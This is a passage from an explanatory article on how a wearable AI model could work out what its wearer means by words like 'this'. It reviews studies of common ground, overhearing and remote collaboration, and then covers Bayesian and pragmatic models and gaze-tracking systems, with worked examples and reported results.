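Brown-Schmidt and Joy Hanna reconcile the findings differently, suggesting that common ground has stronger effects when people build it up in live conversation than when they listen to recordings. Barr replies that the data look much alike once researchers analyse them the same way. People also differ, and Ryskin and colleagues (2014) link some of this variation to working memory and the ability to suppress a response.

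The debate was still unresolved when Barr and colleagues (2025) reviewed it in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*. They describe a newer proposal, that listeners weigh both perspectives at once and adjust the weights to the situation, but doubt that it fits the evidence on how people recognise words. Much of the debate concerns a few hundred milliseconds of processing, so the findings that both camps accept are more useful to someone designing an assistant. Both accept that listeners favour what the speaker can see, but that a well-matching object only the listener can see still slows them down, and that they sometimes pick it up.

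### Hearing every word from outside the conversation

The listeners in these experiments were all being spoken to, but an assistant will often be recording while the wearer talks to somebody else. Suppose the wearer and a partner compare two olive oils over dinner and end up calling one "the good one". The next day, the wearer asks the assistant to order the good one.

*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper about dialogue programs, describes the roles Clark distinguished. Besides the speaker and the addressee, a conversation can have side participants, who belong to it but are not currently addressed, and overhearers, who have no part in it. Overhearers include people who listen to a recording later, as an assistant would if it searched last night's audio.

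In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark tested overhearers with a version of the card-ordering task. While a director and a matcher worked through the figures, other people listened in and tried to arrange the same figures. The overhearers heard every word the matchers heard but placed fewer figures correctly, and those who started listening in the third round did worse than those who listened from the beginning.

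In Schober and Clark's explanation, the director adds details only until the matcher is satisfied. An overhearer who needs one more detail doesn't get it, and one who understood sooner gains nothing from the extra talk.

Would it help an overhearer to see everything as well? Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, had directors do six rounds with one partner and then start again with a second. During the first six rounds the second partner sat in one of four places, with eight groups of students for each:

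| Where the second partner had been | Heard the talk | Saw the figures | Time for the first round together | Director's words per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, as a silent side participant | Yes | Yes | 70 seconds | 15 |
| In the next room, watching on video | Yes | Yes | 128 seconds | 23 |
| Two metres behind the director | Yes | No | 217 seconds | 46 |
| In another room, doing something else | No | No | 196 seconds | 30 |

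The video watchers had the same view of the figures and heard the same talk as the side participants, and the directors knew this from the start. The video watchers' first round with the directors still took almost twice as long as the side participants' did. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that directors were less sure what someone outside the conversation had followed, and so took less for granted. The video watchers came from a different university from the other groups, which weakens the comparison a little, although the directors in all four groups had been about equally fast with their first partners.

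Hearing the talk without seeing the figures did not help. Partners who had sat behind the director were no faster than those who had heard nothing, and directors used more words with them. An assistant on audio-only glasses would have a similar problem if the couple had spent the evening saying "this one" and "that one".

People who had missed the earlier conversation caught up by taking part for a few minutes. By the sixth round with the new partner, all four groups needed between 38 and 49 seconds.

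### Mending a bicycle through someone else's camera

The closest human counterpart to a wearable assistant is a person who tries to help someone while watching through a camera on that person's head. Kraut, Fussell and Siegel studied this arrangement with students repairing a bicycle in *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (2003). The student, or worker, wore a small camera just above the left eye and a tiny screen in front of the right. A helper elsewhere saw the camera picture and talked the worker through jobs such as attaching the saddle.

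In the first experiment, 60 students worked either alone or with a remote bicycle expert. Those with an expert averaged 7.5 minutes per task and earned 79% of the quality points, while those working alone averaged 16.5 minutes and earned 51%. But pairs whose expert could see the camera picture were neither faster nor more accurate than pairs who could only talk and listen.

The video changed how workers and helpers talked. Workers spent less time describing what they were holding or had just finished, and helpers offered more advice without being asked. When a worker did describe the state of the bicycle, helpers with video responded with help 56% of the time, compared with 42% for helpers without it. Because these helpers could already see its state, they were more likely to take the remark as a request.

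In the second experiment, each of 25 workers did one repair with the helper beside them, one with the head-mounted camera and one with sound alone. Repairs took about 9 minutes and 80 utterances with the helper beside the worker. They took about 13 minutes in both other conditions, with 138 utterances for the camera and 123 for sound alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Repair times did not differ reliably between expert helpers and novices who had done the repairs once and watched a training tape.

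The head-mounted camera didn't show parts on the table or on the far side of the bicycle until the worker turned towards them. It didn't always point at what the worker was attending to, and the helper couldn't see the worker's face. The helper could see the worker's hands, but often not enough of the scene to tell what the worker was pointing at. With small parts, even the action could be unclear, and one helper had to ask whether the worker was "loosening or tightening or what?"

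Workers nevertheless talked as though the helper could see what they saw. One showed the camera a part and said "look at this", and the helper replied "look at what?" Others asked whether the helper could see the table or the place they were pointing to. Such questions were common with video and almost absent in the other two conditions, because people sitting together can tell what they both see and people on an audio line know they share no view. The workers had this trouble even though their own screens showed the camera picture, whereas someone wearing glasses without a display can't check what is in the frame.

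Helpers also couldn't point at anything. Workers said "this" and "these" about parts they brought into view, while helpers on video hardly used such words. One helper said, "If I could point to it, it's right there".

Kraut and colleagues suspected that the narrow view and the effort of aiming the camera had cancelled out the benefit of seeing. In *Effects of head-mounted and scene-oriented video systems on remote collaboration*, Fussell, Setlock and Kraut (2003) tested a fixed camera that showed the whole work area. Pairs assembled a robot in five conditions: side by side, with sound alone, with a head-mounted camera that also tracked the worker's eyes, with the fixed camera, and with both cameras. Pairs were again fastest side by side, and they were faster with the fixed camera than with sound alone. They rated their work lowest with sound alone and with the head-mounted camera. An overview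 of the scene seems to have been more useful to helpers than a moving close-up, even one that showed where the worker was looking.

A modern wide-angle lens would keep more of the bicycle in the picture, so these results probably overstate how much camera glasses would miss today.

### How people recover

People also misjudge what they can both see, even when they sit across a table from each other, but they tend to recover quickly. The listeners in the candle experiments usually lost less than a second, and some pulled back a hand that was already moving. When the helper asked "Look at what?", the worker replied by asking whether the helper could see how warped the part was, and that short exchange settled what "this" meant.

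Often only one person needs to speak to correct a misunderstanding. In the bicycle study, a helper asked for something to go down a little more. The worker moved it, the helper asked for a little more, and the worker moved it again, until the helper said "right there". Each movement showed the helper how the worker had understood the last instruction.

Clark and Krych (2004) studied pairs building Lego models, in which a director gave instructions and a builder assembled the bricks. Pairs were much faster when the director could see the builder's workspace. A builder might hold a brick over a likely spot and wait, and the director would respond by changing the instruction mid-sentence. Builders who worked from recorded instructions, with nobody watching, made many more mistakes.

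An assistant should give the wearer a chance to correct a mistake before it acts, since even people don't get every "this" right at the first attempt. If a partner in the kitchen picks up the soy sauce by mistake, the other person can say "no, the oil" before the partner leaves for the shop. An assistant has no hand for the wearer to watch, so it would have to name the product before ordering it to give the wearer the same chance.

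## How can an assistant calculate what was meant?

Before an assistant can name a product for the wearer to accept or correct, it has to pick one. The wearer's intent is hidden, so the assistant has to work back to it from the evidence: words, glances, gestures and whatever came before. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence. For a request such as "order more of this", one version is:

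P(i | u, g, p, s, h) ∝ P(i | s, h) × P(u | i, s, h) × P(g | i, s) × P(p | i, s)

Here i is one possible intent, u the wearer's words, g their gaze, p any pointing, s the scene, and h earlier talk and purchases. The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant calculates the right-hand side for each possible intent, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

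The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the intent before the assistant takes the words, gaze and pointing into account. A nearly empty bottle on the counter raises the prior for restocking it. The other three factors are likelihoods. P(g | i, s), for example, is the probability that the wearer would look around as they did if they meant the vinegar. Likelihoods are easy to confuse with the reverse probability, here the probability that the wearer means the vinegar given that they looked at it. The two can differ a lot, because people look at many things they aren't talking about. P(u | i, s, h) is the probability of the words given the intent, and the wearer is more likely to say "more" about something they have bought before. The result on the left is the posterior.

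### Three bottles

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant already knows that the wearer wants to buy one of the three bottles, but not which one. The words fit all three equally well and the wearer isn't pointing, so those two factors cancel out.

| Bottle | Prior | Gaze likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if the wearer cannot have seen the oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
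| Olive oil | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vinegar | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Soy sauce | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The gaze evidence favours the vinegar over the oil by two to one. But the oil was two and a half times as likely to begin with, so it remains slightly more likely.

Now suppose a cereal box stood between the wearer's eyes and the oil, while the camera, a few centimetres to the side, still recorded its label. The wearer can't have meant the oil by "this", so the assistant drops it and rescales the other two probabilities. Vinegar rises to 0.80 and soy sauce to 0.20. The answer has changed because the box hid the oil from the wearer, even though the picture and the gaze record are the same as before.

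On glasses without an eye tracker, the assistant has only head direction, a vaguer signal. If the three likelihoods were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the posterior would be about 0.53, 0.24 and 0.23, which is close to the prior. The assistant therefore depends heavily on its assumptions about what this wearer usually buys.

### Evidence that overlaps

The formula multiplies the likelihoods for words, gaze and pointing as if they were independent once the intent is known. *Interpreting Multimodal Referring Expressions in Real Time* (Whitney, Eldon and colleagues, 2016) makes the same assumption in a program that helped a robot hand people kitchenware. The program kept a probability for each object and updated it 14 times a second from the person's speech and arm positions. If an arm pointed far away from every object, the program gave all of them the same likelihood, so someone scratching their nose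 didn't affect the result. The robot handed over the right item on the first attempt 80% of the time.

Whitney and colleagues also simulated a kitchen with 70 ingredients, using typed requests and artificial gestures. The program used the order of ingredients in 42,212 online recipes to estimate what people were likely to ask for next. Its accuracy reached 96%, even though half of the typed requests were deliberately ambiguous.

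Independence fails when two pieces of evidence come from the same source. A camera may record one glance at the vinegar across many frames, and a poorly designed program might count each frame as fresh evidence. If it counts the gaze likelihoods in the table just twice, the posterior becomes 0.38 for the oil, 0.60 for the vinegar and 0.03 for the soy sauce. The assistant now favors the vinegar, with more confidence than before, although it has learned nothing new. An error in estimating the wearer's head position can have a similar effect, because it shifts the gaze and pointing estimates in the same direction.

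Words and gestures also depend on each other. Someone who is pointing can say "this", while someone with both hands full is more likely to say "the oil".

The timing of these signals relative to one another also helps a program identify what a person means. In *Exploring Temporal Dependencies in Multimodal Referring Expressions with Mixed Reality*, Sibirtseva, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2019) recorded 30 people making 20 requests each for Lego blocks, several of which looked alike. A person might turn towards an unrelated block, then towards the right one just before speaking, and point at it while saying "this". A program that treated speech, head direction and pointing as independent found the right block at its first attempt in 56% of requests. When the researchers added a factor for the time gaps between the signals, accuracy rose to 68% and the average decision time fell from 25 seconds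 to 15. Adjusting that factor to each person's habits raised accuracy to 77%.

The calculation can also mislead when the list of candidates omits the object the wearer means. Because the assistant rescales the results to add up to 1, it will give three listed bottles confident-looking probabilities even if the wearer means the washing-up liquid beside the sink. A careful design reserves some probability for "none of these".

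### Why did the speaker choose these words?

The Rational Speech Act model offers a way to calculate the factor for words. It comes from Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, and it assumes that speakers choose words to be informative and that listeners know this. In the form that psychologists now generally use, it has three layers:

L₀(o | u) ∝ T(u, o) × P(o)

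S₁(u | o) ∝ exp(α log L₀(o | u) − cost(u))

L₁(o | u) ∝ S₁(u | o) × P(o)

L₀ is an imaginary literal listener, who considers every object o that the words u are true of. T(u, o) is 1 if the words are true of the object and 0 otherwise. S₁ is a speaker who prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object and that take little effort to say. The number α sets how strongly the speaker favours the most useful words. L₁ is the listener the model is about, who hears the words and asks which object would have led such a speaker to say them.

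Suppose two green bottles are on the counter. One holds oil and has a plain cap, and the other holds vinegar and has a cork. The wearer could say "the green one" or "the corked one". Let the bottles be equally likely in advance, set α to 1 and ignore costs.

1. For the literal listener, "green" leaves both bottles at 0.5, while "corked" gives the vinegar a probability of 1.
2. A speaker who wants the oil can only say "green". A speaker who wants the vinegar could say either, but "corked" is twice as useful, so they say it with probability 2/3 and "green" with probability 1/3.
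3. The listener who hears "green" compares 1 × 0.5 for the oil with 1/3 × 0.5 for the vinegar. The posterior is 0.75 for the oil and 0.25 for the vinegar.

"Green" is true of both bottles, but someone who wanted the vinegar would probably have mentioned the cork.

Such a listener learns less from the word "this", because it is true of anything within view. But if the oil has a short name and the vinegar a long one, "this" makes the vinegar slightly more likely, since a speaker who wanted the oil could easily have said "the oil".

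Frank and Goodman tested their version with sets of simple shapes and 745 online participants. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and a second bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". A third group also bet on the object, but knew only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. The researchers used the third group's bets as the prior, a measure of how much each object stood out. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the second group's bets, or 0.87 excluding cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

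That fit depends on a prior measured from people looking at the same picture. Frank and Goodman say there is no method for calculating this prior in advance, and an assistant in a kitchen can't survey 276 people about which bottle stands out. The fit also describes people's average answers. Franke and Degen (2016) found in *Reasoning in Reference Games* that a model predicts people's answers better when it allows them to differ in how deeply they reason. For example, a wearer who never thought about the cork may say "the green one" and mean the vinegar.

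*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that the classic model also handles one remark at a time, in a scene that doesn't change. But in a kitchen, the wearer may pick up another bottle before finishing a sentence.

### Two views of the same counter

In the cereal-box example, the assistant either kept the oil or dropped it. Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016), in *Perspective-taking behavior as the probabilistic weighing of multiple domains*, proposed that human listeners do something in between. This is the proposal that Barr and colleagues doubted in their 2025 review. With w as the weight on the listener's own view, it is:

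P(o | u) ∝ w × P(u | o, own) × P(o | own) + (1 − w) × P(u | o, speaker) × P(o | speaker)

"Own" stands for the set of objects the listener can see, and "speaker" for the set the listener thinks the speaker can see. A listener with w = 1 ignores the speaker's view, and one with w = 0 considers only the speaker's view.

*Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication* (Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller, 2020) estimated the weight from 76 pairs of people who took turns giving each other instructions. Speakers mentioned a banana's size 8% of the time when they could see only one banana, 98% when both people could see a big and a small one, and 66% when only the speaker could see the second one. Solving 0.66 = 0.98w + 0.08(1 − w), where w is the weight on the speaker's own view, gives w = 0.64, so speakers relied somewhat more on their own view than on their partner's.

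A weight of w = 0.27 best fit the listeners' eye movements. Ryskin and colleagues are cautious about comparing the two figures because they had to assume that the share of looks an object receives equals the probability that the listener thinks it is the one meant. Both weights fell during the session as people came to rely more on their partner's view.

The weight also depends on how obvious the difference between the views is. In *Modelling reference production using the simultaneity approach*, Heller and Stevenson (2018) estimated that speakers gave their partner's view a weight of 0.92 when a dark background marked the objects their partner couldn't see. The weight was 0.48 in an earlier study where speakers had to remember that their partner didn't know what an object, such as a crayon shaped like a Lego brick, was for.

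*The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) argues that people give their own view some weight because considering another person's view takes effort, and they put in as much effort as they expect to need. In the paper's simulations, listeners did best by giving some weight to each view once considering the other person's view took enough effort. In the first experiment, with 83 pairs, speakers used 1.25 more words on average when curtains hid part of the grid from them, as if to guard against objects that only the listener could see. The second experiment found that scripted directors like those in the candle studies gave less information than listeners would naturally expect, and that listeners made fewer mistakes as they adjusted.

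Considering the wearer's view doesn't tire a program, so it doesn't need to copy the human weights. It could instead set w to the probability that the wearer knows about the hidden object. If the assistant estimates a 30% chance that the wearer saw the oil over the cereal box, the formula gives 0.15 for the oil, 0.68 for the vinegar and 0.17 for the soy sauce. The oil is now unlikely, but the assistant doesn't rule it out, because the wearer may have seen it.

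### Working back from actions to goals

What the wearer does before speaking is also evidence. Inverse planning starts from a model of how a sensible person would pursue each possible goal, then asks which goal best explains what the person actually did. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, extended it to cover words as well. Leaving out the terms for how the surroundings change, their formula is:

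P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g) × P(π | g) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, π) × P(uₜ | sₜ, π)

In this formula, g is the person's goal (not gaze), π is a joint plan for the person and the assistant, aₜ is the person's action at step t, uₜ is anything they say, and sₜ is the state of the scene. The symbol ∏ means the program multiplies the terms for all the steps.

For each possible goal, the program works out an efficient joint plan. It assumes that the person usually acts efficiently toward the goal, with occasional lapses. It also picks out a few important steps from the plan and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to describe those steps in the words they used. Goals that explain both the actions and the words become more probable.

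The formula omits the assistant's own actions because the program might otherwise treat its inaction so far as evidence that the person had a goal that needed no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on 30 problems in a maze game and 25 in a simulated household. In the maze, a player wants one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. In one problem, the player asks for "this" door while standing equally close to two, and the program works out from the player's route which one they need. In the household, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives, and the assistant must infer that it should bring three of each.

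One hundred people also judged the maze problems, with 50 sets of ratings for each. The results show how much the program gained from using both kinds of evidence:

| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal, maze | Probability given to the true goal, household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | Not tested |

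The full program's judgments about goals correlated at 0.93 with the average human rating. The median correlation for individual participants was 0.85, though one person's answers are noisier than a program's. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, gave the true gem a probability of 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. That result is now dated, and the model received only the final frame of each animation.

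These tests were much simpler than working in a real kitchen. The program received an exact symbolic description of the scene, so it never had to recognise a bottle in poor light. It also checked every possible goal in turn, a method the researchers say stops working when there are too many goals and plans. And it couldn't ask a question, even when several goals remained plausible.

### Answering in one step

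A vision-language model can infer "olive oil" from the frames and the words without a list of goals or a table of likelihoods. *SemanticScanpath* (2025), which describes a robot that responds to speech and gaze, writes this kind of approach as O* = Φ(u, g(t), O). Here u is what the user says, g(t) is the user's gaze over time, O is the set of objects, and O* is the subset the user means. The system converts the gaze record to text, and a language model computes Φ.

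A large model can cover more situations than explicit models, whose designer has to decide in advance which products, goals and phrases to include. It can recognise an unfamiliar label and can infer, without special programming, that someone holding a lettuce may want a salad dressing.

The drawback is that Φ has no separate parts to inspect. If the assistant with the three-bottle table orders the wrong thing, an engineer can check whether the prior or the gaze likelihood caused the mistake. With a one-step model, the engineer has only an answer and perhaps an explanation, which may not describe how the model reached the answer. A developer can also ask for probabilities, but they won't necessarily change as Bayes' rule requires when the developer adds a fact, such as the cereal box. An explicit model can still be wrong if its prior is bad.

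Several recent systems combine the two approaches. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to suggest goals a person might have, which researchers would otherwise list by hand, and to estimate how likely each action would be given each goal. *AutoToM* (2025) does the same without the fixed model structure that limited some earlier combinations to a few kinds of problem.

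In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model translates pictures and a written description into a small symbolic model of the scene and the person in it, and a conventional program does the inference. The paper compares the system's answers with human judgments about short animations, such as one of a student looking for a lunch truck. The system, which uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched those judgments better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o or OpenAI's o3 did when each answered directly. It also did better than a version in which Gemini built the same symbolic model but made the final inference itself, which suggests that part of the gain came from the explicit calculation.

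All three of those models are old, so the comparison doesn't show how current ones would do. The scenes were also simple grids. Ying and colleagues had the model read them one square at a time because it was unreliable at reading a whole picture, and a real scene such as a kitchen counter is harder to divide into squares.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a system for building tasks in which the person and the robot see the target structure from different sides. A language model predicts what the person would do for each goal they might have, and a second step compares these predictions with what the person did to estimate how likely each goal is. The system then uses these probabilities to plan and to talk with the person.

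When a language model supplies the likelihoods, engineers can only partly inspect the uncertainty. They can see, for example, that a gaze likelihood of 0.6 made the vinegar the likelier choice, but not why the model gave 0.6 rather than 0.3.

*GazeSplat* (2026), a system for a mobile robot, uses the language model only to parse the request into an action and the objects it applies to. If the user names an object, the system uses the name. For a word such as "this", it checks where the user was looking when they said it. It accepts an object if its share of the gaze evidence is high enough, or if a lower share still exceeds a minimum and beats the runner-up's by a set ratio. If a shopping assistant applied a similar rule to its posterior and required a ratio of two, it would not accept the olive oil at 0.50 against 0.40 for the vinegar.

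## How much does eye gaze reveal about the object meant?

The three-bottle example used invented gaze likelihoods. Real ones would depend on how accurately the glasses measure where the wearer is looking and how often people look at an object while asking about it.

Eyes rest on one spot for a moment (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade). People take in very little during a saccade, so programs usually keep only the fixations. Wilson, Sendhilnathan and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Gaze as a Signal for Conveying User Attention in Contextual AI Systems*, separated the two with a speed threshold of 100 degrees per second and ignored any fixation shorter than 150 milliseconds. A program can then compare the position and the start and end times of each remaining fixation with the objects in the picture and the words in the request.

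### Degrees and centimetres

An eye tracker estimates a direction, so engineers give its error as an angle. How far the estimate lands from the true spot depends on the distance:

offset = distance × tan(error)

The Project Aria recordings that Wilson and colleagues used have a median gaze error of 1.5 degrees, or 1.6 cm at 60 cm and 5.2 cm at two metres. If the wearer looks at the middle of a bottle seven centimetres wide from 60 cm away, an estimate with that error still falls on the bottle, but from two metres away it may fall on the one next to it.

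Wilson and colleagues compared such errors with the sizes of real objects, using about three hours of recordings of people cooking, cleaning and working in a furnished apartment. They treated each object's outline as a circle and took its radius as the largest tolerable tracking error. Objects that people fixated on within two metres had an average radius of 4.07 degrees, and those between one and two metres away averaged 3.3 degrees. Objects that people were holding or otherwise handling averaged 10.81 degrees.

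The researchers assumed an error of up to three degrees in daily wear, because glasses slip and people move about. At that level, a tracker could place gaze reliably on most objects within a metre and on nearly all the objects people were handling, but on only about half of those between one and two metres away. The circle overstates the margin for tall, thin objects such as bottles. When half of each object's narrowest width is used instead, the average for fixated objects drops to 3.12 degrees, barely more than the assumed error. Lifting the oil bottle towards the face therefore makes it easier to place the wearer's gaze on it, as well as to capture it on camera.

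### Looking before speaking

Even a perfect eye tracker would record many looks unrelated to the request. *G-VOILA* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied when these looks occur by asking 21 people wearing eye-tracking glasses to put questions to an imaginary assistant in a supermarket, a museum or a home. The participants received no answers. They asked 418 usable questions, and the researchers then marked in the video which fixations were relevant to each one.

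Participants typically looked at the object before they asked about it. The first relevant look in the 20 seconds before the question came a median of 3.5 seconds ahead of it, and 4.6 seconds on average. Relevant looks were most frequent as the participant said a pronoun such as "this", and their share fell just afterwards. Participants also looked longer at what they were asking about. The longest relevant fixation averaged about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for the longest irrelevant one.

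*Resolving Ambiguity in Gaze-Facilitated Visual Assistant Interaction Paradigm* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same study's data, found that more than 20% of fixations were off target throughout the question, and about 50% towards the end. The figures may be higher in everyday use. The participants had watched a live display of their own gaze beforehand and knew the assistant was supposed to use it, so they may have looked more deliberately than usual.

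These percentages show why the timing of a look matters. Suppose the wearer glances at the vinegar, with the same priors as before: 0.5 for the oil, 0.2 for the vinegar and 0.3 for the soy sauce. If the glance comes on the word "this", when perhaps 70% of looks land on the right bottle and the rest divide evenly between the other two, the posterior is 0.54 for the vinegar and 0.29 for the oil. If it comes at the end of the request, when only 50% of looks land on the right bottle, the oil leads by 0.42 to 0.33. (This is a simplification, because many stray looks would land on neither of the other bottles.)

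### GazePointAR: replacing the pronoun

An early system missed the best moment. Lee, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *GazePointAR*, built a voice assistant on Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset that turned a question containing a pronoun into one that a text-only language model could answer. With a wearer who looked at a bottle of juice and asked "How much is this?", it worked as follows:

1. The program searched the question for any of 13 pronouns, including "this", "those", "there" and "her".
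2. When it found one, the headset took a photograph and logged where the wearer was looking and pointing.
3. Three recognition services listed the objects, printed text and celebrities in the photograph. The program attached text to an object if the two overlapped by at least 70%, keeping up to five pieces, largest first.
4. The program found the object at the gaze point and replaced "this" with a description, in this case "bottle with text that says Naked Mighty Mango 290 calories". If the gaze point was not on any object, it used the five nearest pieces of text.
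5. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, received the new question along with the last five exchanges, and the headset read out its answer.

The whole process took about 7.5 seconds. For plural pronouns such as "these", the program widened the gaze point to a box half the width and half the height of the photograph.

Twelve people tried GazePointAR in a laboratory. When they had to find a recipe for a jar of pasta sauce, all of them looked at the jar and said "this" without pointing. They ranked GazePointAR about as natural as Google's voice assistant, but gave it a lower usability score, 62 out of 100 compared with 80 for Google's. Some would rather have named the sauce, while others weren't sure how to pronounce the brand and were glad they didn't have to say it.

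The participants then made up 32 questions of their own, and GazePointAR answered 13 satisfactorily. Lee and colleagues built a second version with a different object recogniser and GPT-3.5, which received the original question and a description of what the wearer was looking at. The lead researcher wore it for four hours a day over five days and got satisfactory answers to 20 of 48 questions.

Those success rates, 41% and 42%, are a poor measure of how much gaze reveals, because many failures had other causes. The recogniser could identify a car but not its model, and it couldn't recognise gym equipment at all. The language model had no access to current shop prices. Other failures came from how the system handled gaze, which it sampled only once, just after the question ended, when about half of looks may be off target. It therefore couldn't work out a question about a car that had already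 driven past, or "Which is healthier, this or that?", which requires two looks at different moments.

### G-VOILA: choosing the frame

Wang, Shi and colleagues designed their assistant around the timing they had observed. It recorded video and gaze continuously, then used the gaze record to select key frames. It favoured moments when the eyes rested on something, and the researchers recommend also using the timing of the spoken words, because a frame from a stray glance would make every later step use the wrong object. A segmentation program then outlined the objects at the gaze points, other models described the scene, and GPT-4 used the results to rewrite the question in full and answer it.

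Sixteen people tested the prototype in a supermarket or a home-like room. After asking their questions, they marked the objects they had meant. The researchers measured recall, the share of those objects that appeared in the answer, and precision, the share of objects in the answer that the participant had meant. They also ran versions that used gaze only to choose the frame, only to find the place within the frame, or not at all.

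Overall recall was 89.1% with gaze and 76.9% without it. But that average includes questions in which the participant named the object, where recall was already 93.6% without gaze. The questions that left the name out are closer to "order more of this":

| How the system found the object | Recall, object not named | Precision, object not named |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 58.6% | 41.7% |
| Gaze to choose the frame only | 62.9% | 43.9% |
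| Centre of the camera picture | 62.7% | 50.1% |
| Gaze predicted from the picture alone | 62.2% | 50.7% |
| Gaze to find the place only | 72.5% | 62.7% |
| Gaze for both | 80.1% | 70.7% |

Choosing the frame by gaze added about four points of recall on its own, but nearly eight when the system also used gaze to find the place. Most glasses now on sale have no eye tracker, so the row for the centre of the picture is the most relevant to them. Head direction provided only about a fifth of the gain in recall that full gaze tracking did.

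Precision matters more for a purchase than for a question. An answer that covers both the vinegar and the oil still tells the wearer what they wanted to know, but an order for both includes an item they didn't want. Even with gaze, nearly 30% of the objects in the answers to these questions were ones the participant hadn't meant. The researchers attributed much of the shortfall to the vision models, which date from 2023 or earlier and had trouble recognising fruit wrapped in plastic, for example.

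### Gazeify Then Voiceify: correcting a wrong selection

Gaze also doesn't show how much of a thing the wearer means. Somebody looking at a flower in a vase on a shelf may mean the flower, the flower and vase together, or the whole shelf. In *Gazeify Then Voiceify*, Zhang, Todi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that names its guess and lets the user correct it. The system is meant for glasses without a display, but they tested it with a Meta Quest Pro headset as a stand-in.

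The user looks at an object and presses a button. The program collects the gaze points from half a second before the press to half a second after, and groups them by colour, depth, position and eye speed. It takes the centre of the largest group, so a brief stray glance should have little effect. A segmentation model then outlines whatever is at that point, and GPT-4o mini, a vision-language model, describes the selection aloud, for example as the cup to the left of the gold album. If the selection is wrong, the user can say something like "the red one to the left".

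Twenty-three people each selected 36 objects in a room set up as a coffee shop, standing 60 to 100 cm away. The researchers varied the size of the objects, the clutter around them, and whether an object had several parts or stood among similar ones. They counted a selection as correct only if the outline followed the object's boundary and covered at least 90% of it.

Gaze alone produced a correct outline in 53% of the 828 trials. The researchers counted 392 errors:

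- 136 outlines of the background, such as the desktop
- 107 of a different object
- 91 of only part of the right object
- 58 of the right object together with something else

In about 71% of trials, the outline included at least part of the right object. A partial outline can be enough. If a user wants to order more olive oil, the program can outline only the label, as long as it infers that the user means the bottle. One participant similarly complained that a smart system should treat the whole marker pen as the target, not just the cap.

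Participants tried to correct the selection by voice in 409 trials and succeeded in 239 (58%), usually with a single command. In 62 of those 239, the original outline had been right, but the description had misled them into thinking it was wrong. Of the 328 real errors they tried to fix, they fixed 177 (54%) within the two attempts the study allowed. They never tried to correct another 64 errors, about one in six of all wrong selections, apparently because the description sounded right. Saying the product's name before ordering is a useful check, but it will not catch every mistake.

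Corrections failed most often because the program hadn't detected the object the user was describing. Zhang, Todi and colleagues counted 104 such detection errors, 57 cases in which the model misunderstood the command, and 21 in which speech recognition got the words wrong. Better speech recognition alone would therefore have prevented few of these failures. Corrections were also slow. Searching for possible objects took 8.7 seconds on average, and choosing among them took another 5.3.

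### Giving gaze to a vision-language model

These three systems turn gaze into a point and then find the object there. Wang, Chen and colleagues instead add it to the numbers a vision-language model uses for the picture. For each key frame, their method, GLARIFY, makes a heatmap, a grey image that is brighter where the user looked more. It then cuts the heatmap into the same patches as the frame and combines each pair:

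V′ = V + f(G)

V is the list of numbers for one patch of the frame, G is the matching patch of the heatmap, and f is a small trainable layer that converts G into a list of the same length as V. The model then uses V′ in place of V. It still receives the whole picture, with the attended patches altered, so it can use objects the user didn't look at. The new layer adds only 0.034% to the model's size.

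Training such a model takes many examples, and gaze recordings are expensive, so the researchers instead used videos in which annotators had moved a mouse over the things they were describing. Mouse traces are less noisy than gaze, so in some examples the researchers replaced the trace in one frame with one from an unrelated phrase. Because they knew which trace was false, they could get GPT-4o to write reasoning that rejected it, and train the model on that reasoning.

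The original model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, answered 28.3% of 2,000 test questions correctly. Adding the gaze heatmap without the reasoning raised this to 29.9%, and the full method reached 38.1%, so most of the gain came from teaching the model to discount stray looks. However, a program graded the answers against ones GPT-4o had written. The test also used the same kind of altered mouse traces as the training, so the result doesn't show that the method can filter the stray looks of real eyes, which may follow different patterns.

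*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents EgoGazeVQA, a benchmark that uses gaze data from first-person video. Vision-language models generated questions based on where the camera wearer had looked, and human annotators refined them. The researchers gave the tested models gaze data as text, as marks on the frames, or as a salience map, which highlights where the person looked. Models did poorly with the video alone and significantly better with gaze. Paper Notes' *EgoGazeVQA*, a summary of the work, reports that the salience map raised the accuracy of one model, MiniCPM-o, from 35.9% to 53.7%.

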